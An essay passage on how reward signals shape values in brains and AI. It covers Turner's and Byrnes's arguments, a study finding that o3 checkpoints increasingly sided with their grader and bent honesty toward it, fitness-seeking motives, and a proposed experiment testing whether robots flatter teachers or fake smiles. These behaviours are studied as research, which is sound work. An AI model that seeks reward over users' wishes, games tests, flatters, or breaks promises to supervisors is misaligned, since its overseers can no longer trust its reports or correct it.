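Byrnes's detectors respond to simple sights and sounds because, as Turner argues in his 2022 essay, a genome can't wire a detector to a learned idea. It can wire a face detector to the retina, because the retina's cells develop in predictable places. But the brain forms ideas such as death or a friend's good opinion during life, in places that vary from one person to another. Turner concludes that evolution must have shaped people's values with fairly simple tools, such as crude rewards and settings that control learning.

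Turner presents three possibilities. Evolution may have found a way to attach rewards to learned ideas that AI designers could copy, it may have found one they can't copy, or it may be unable to target most such ideas directly. He favours the last. As evidence, he points out that the brains of people blind from birth are organized very differently, yet these people care about others as much as anyone does. He first put the chance that the genome can directly target several interesting kinds of thought at less than 4%, raised it to 8% after a conversation, and then lowered it to 3%.

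Commenters suggested several ways around the obstacle. One was that a crude detector could guide learning until a better one took over, as when a chick learns what its mother looks like. Because the first detector is crude, chicks can also become attached to people. Turner answered that this isn't an example of the genome locating a learned idea, because the chick's detector works directly on what the chick sees.

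Another proposal was to identify an idea by examples. If the genome somehow stored a few pictures of trees, the brain could look for the neuron that responded most strongly to them. Turner thought such schemes sounded plausible but would probably fail in practice. Others argued that animals had circuits for hunger and fear long before they had a cortex. As the newer parts of the brain learn to predict what these circuits will do, they would automatically connect the idea of an armed stranger with fear. Turner accepted that his essay should have discussed this, but asked for evidence that the explanation extends to abstract ideas.

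The dispute is partly about what counts as direct control. A commenter on *The heritability of human values* estimated that describing people's inborn rewards would take thousands of lines of code, while describing everything an adult wants would take millions or billions. Both sides can accept that a small set of inborn rewards leads to a much larger set of learned wants.

A robot's designer can specify a smile in advance, but not approval. Unlike a genome, however, the designer can train a reward decoder on recordings of people's faces, test it, and connect it before the robot starts to learn, much as Cui and colleagues did with people watching a simulated taxi. This brings the built-in signal closer to approval, but it still does not measure approval itself. A frozen decoder will not detect when the robot has learned to flatter people, and a decoder that keeps learning may change what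 it counts as approval.

### Would the robot want smiles at all?

A reward function doesn't necessarily determine what an agent pursues. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever processes in the agent led to it. Rewarding a robot for picking up trash would strengthen its tendencies to recognize trash, look for it and put it away, without necessarily making it want reward. By this argument, a robot rewarded with smiles for tidying might come to pursue tidy rooms.

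It might also come to pursue something else that occurred alongside the smiles. In one experiment, an agent earned reward for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run to the right. Byrnes adds that learned values can oppose the reward function. Many people avoid addictive drugs they know they would enjoy, and some alcoholics take medicine that makes drinking unpleasant.

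Reward can still become an agent's goal. *When is reward ever the optimization target* describes how a simple learning rule could produce an agent that tracks which choice currently seems to give reward and switches after, say, five failures. That agent is planning to get reward, although its learning rule contains no such plan. Byrnes thinks designers could also make reward the goal deliberately. In *Reward button alignment*, he argues that an AI rewarded by the press of a button would want people to press it, much as an addict wants a drug. A reader objected that addicts often want to stop wanting the drug, so a smarter AI might not keep this goal. A fixed reward for a teacher's smiles is similar to the button, since the agent might come to want the smiles themselves.

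Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, directly tested whether language models do what they believe their grader rewards. A grader is whatever scores a model's answers. They trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, graders reward a compact way of writing loops in code, while users prefer the ordinary way. In the other, these preferences are reversed. If each copy then writes loops the way it believes graders reward, the difference between the copies measures how much the model seeks reward over what users want. For other pairs of copies, the documents set the grader's preferences against the developer's or against an invented EU rule.

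The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training and were saved at different points in reinforcement learning. Later versions sided with the grader more. Their honesty also depended more on what they believed the grader rewarded, for instance when finishing a task meant breaking a promise to a supervisor. The measure seems to work, since training another model to exploit its tests raised that model's score on one coding preference from 33 to 86 points. Redwood Research argues in *Fitness-Seekers* that reward is only one of several similar things such models might pursue. In *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, it describes a wider family of motives centred on doing well in training and evaluations.

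Language models learn about rewards and graders from text before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning can strengthen ideas they already have. A small robot trained from scratch has no concept of a grader, and may be more like Turner's trash collector. A robot built on a language model could resemble either.

de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, separates two jobs that reinforcement learning usually gives to the same number. Reward tells the agent how to change its estimates, and it is also what the agent tries to get. In people and animals, he argues, reward signals do only the first job. They are evidence about a hidden quantity, which he calls *basic value*, in roughly the way that light on the retina is evidence about how far away something is. An agent built like this would have no reason to fake the signal, since it would only be misleading itself.

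This is close to the difference between the robot that seeks smiles and the one that treats them as evidence, and it has the same weakness. De Font-Reaulx shows that ordinary reinforcement learning still finds the right values if the signal is correct on average, but not if it is systematically misleading. For example, the agent learns the wrong thing if healthy eating is what matters but the signal is sweetness. A flattered teacher's smile misleads in the same way. When a commenter on *Reward Function Design* proposed a similar separation, Byrnes asked which existing algorithms work like this. The commenter knew of no well-known one that did, but thought some could be adapted.

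### An experiment to compare the designs

An experiment could put all four designs through the same cases. The robots would live in a simulated house and sort objects into a red box and a blue one, with some mistakes, such as dropping glass, costing far more than others. They would see video clips of real people's expressions, along with 50 irrelevant cues. A hidden score would record how well each robot really did. The plan would be:

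1. Give every robot the same network and learning algorithm, so that only the bias differs.
2. Let an outer loop tune each design with the same number of trial runs, using teachers of whom one in ten has reversed signals. Then freeze the settings.
3. Test each design on people whose faces the search never used, in four conditions: ordinary signals, reversed signals, frequent smiles at a phone, and a house where the robot can flatter the teacher or hold up a photo.
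4. Repeat each test with a known reward after every 20th action, after every 100th, and never.

Using 20 new random seeds for each combination gives 4 × 4 × 3 × 20 = 960 test runs. The researchers should publish their predictions beforehand, as Metoyer did. Besides the hidden score, they should record how many serious mistakes each robot makes in its first 100 actions, how long it takes to read its teacher correctly, how many irrelevant cues gain value, and how often it fakes a smile.

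The outer loop should include the photo in half of the searches. Comparing these with the other half would show whether a search can find settings that resist a trick included in the search, and whether those settings also resist flattery, which the search did not include.

A final test would adapt Højmark and colleagues' method to find out what the trained robots pursue. Make two copies of each. For one copy, a screen on the wall shows a smile whenever an object goes into the blue box, while the known reward shows that the teacher wants red. For the other copy, reverse both. The measure is

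P(blue | screen favours blue, teacher wants red) − P(blue | screen favours red, teacher wants blue).

A robot that always follows the screen scores 1, one that always follows the teacher scores −1, and one that ignores both scores 0. The analysis above predicts that the robot with the fixed reward will score near 1. If it scored near −1, Turner's argument would apply even to a robot with a built-in liking for smiles, and the objection that such a robot would seek smiles by any means would be much weaker.

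Testing the attention bias also requires the crossed design from the rat experiment, with faces and a lamp as cues and two distinguishable outcomes, such as a scolding and a jolt to the arm. The bias would count as prepared learning in the strict sense only if the agent learned to predict scoldings faster from faces and jolts faster from the lamp.
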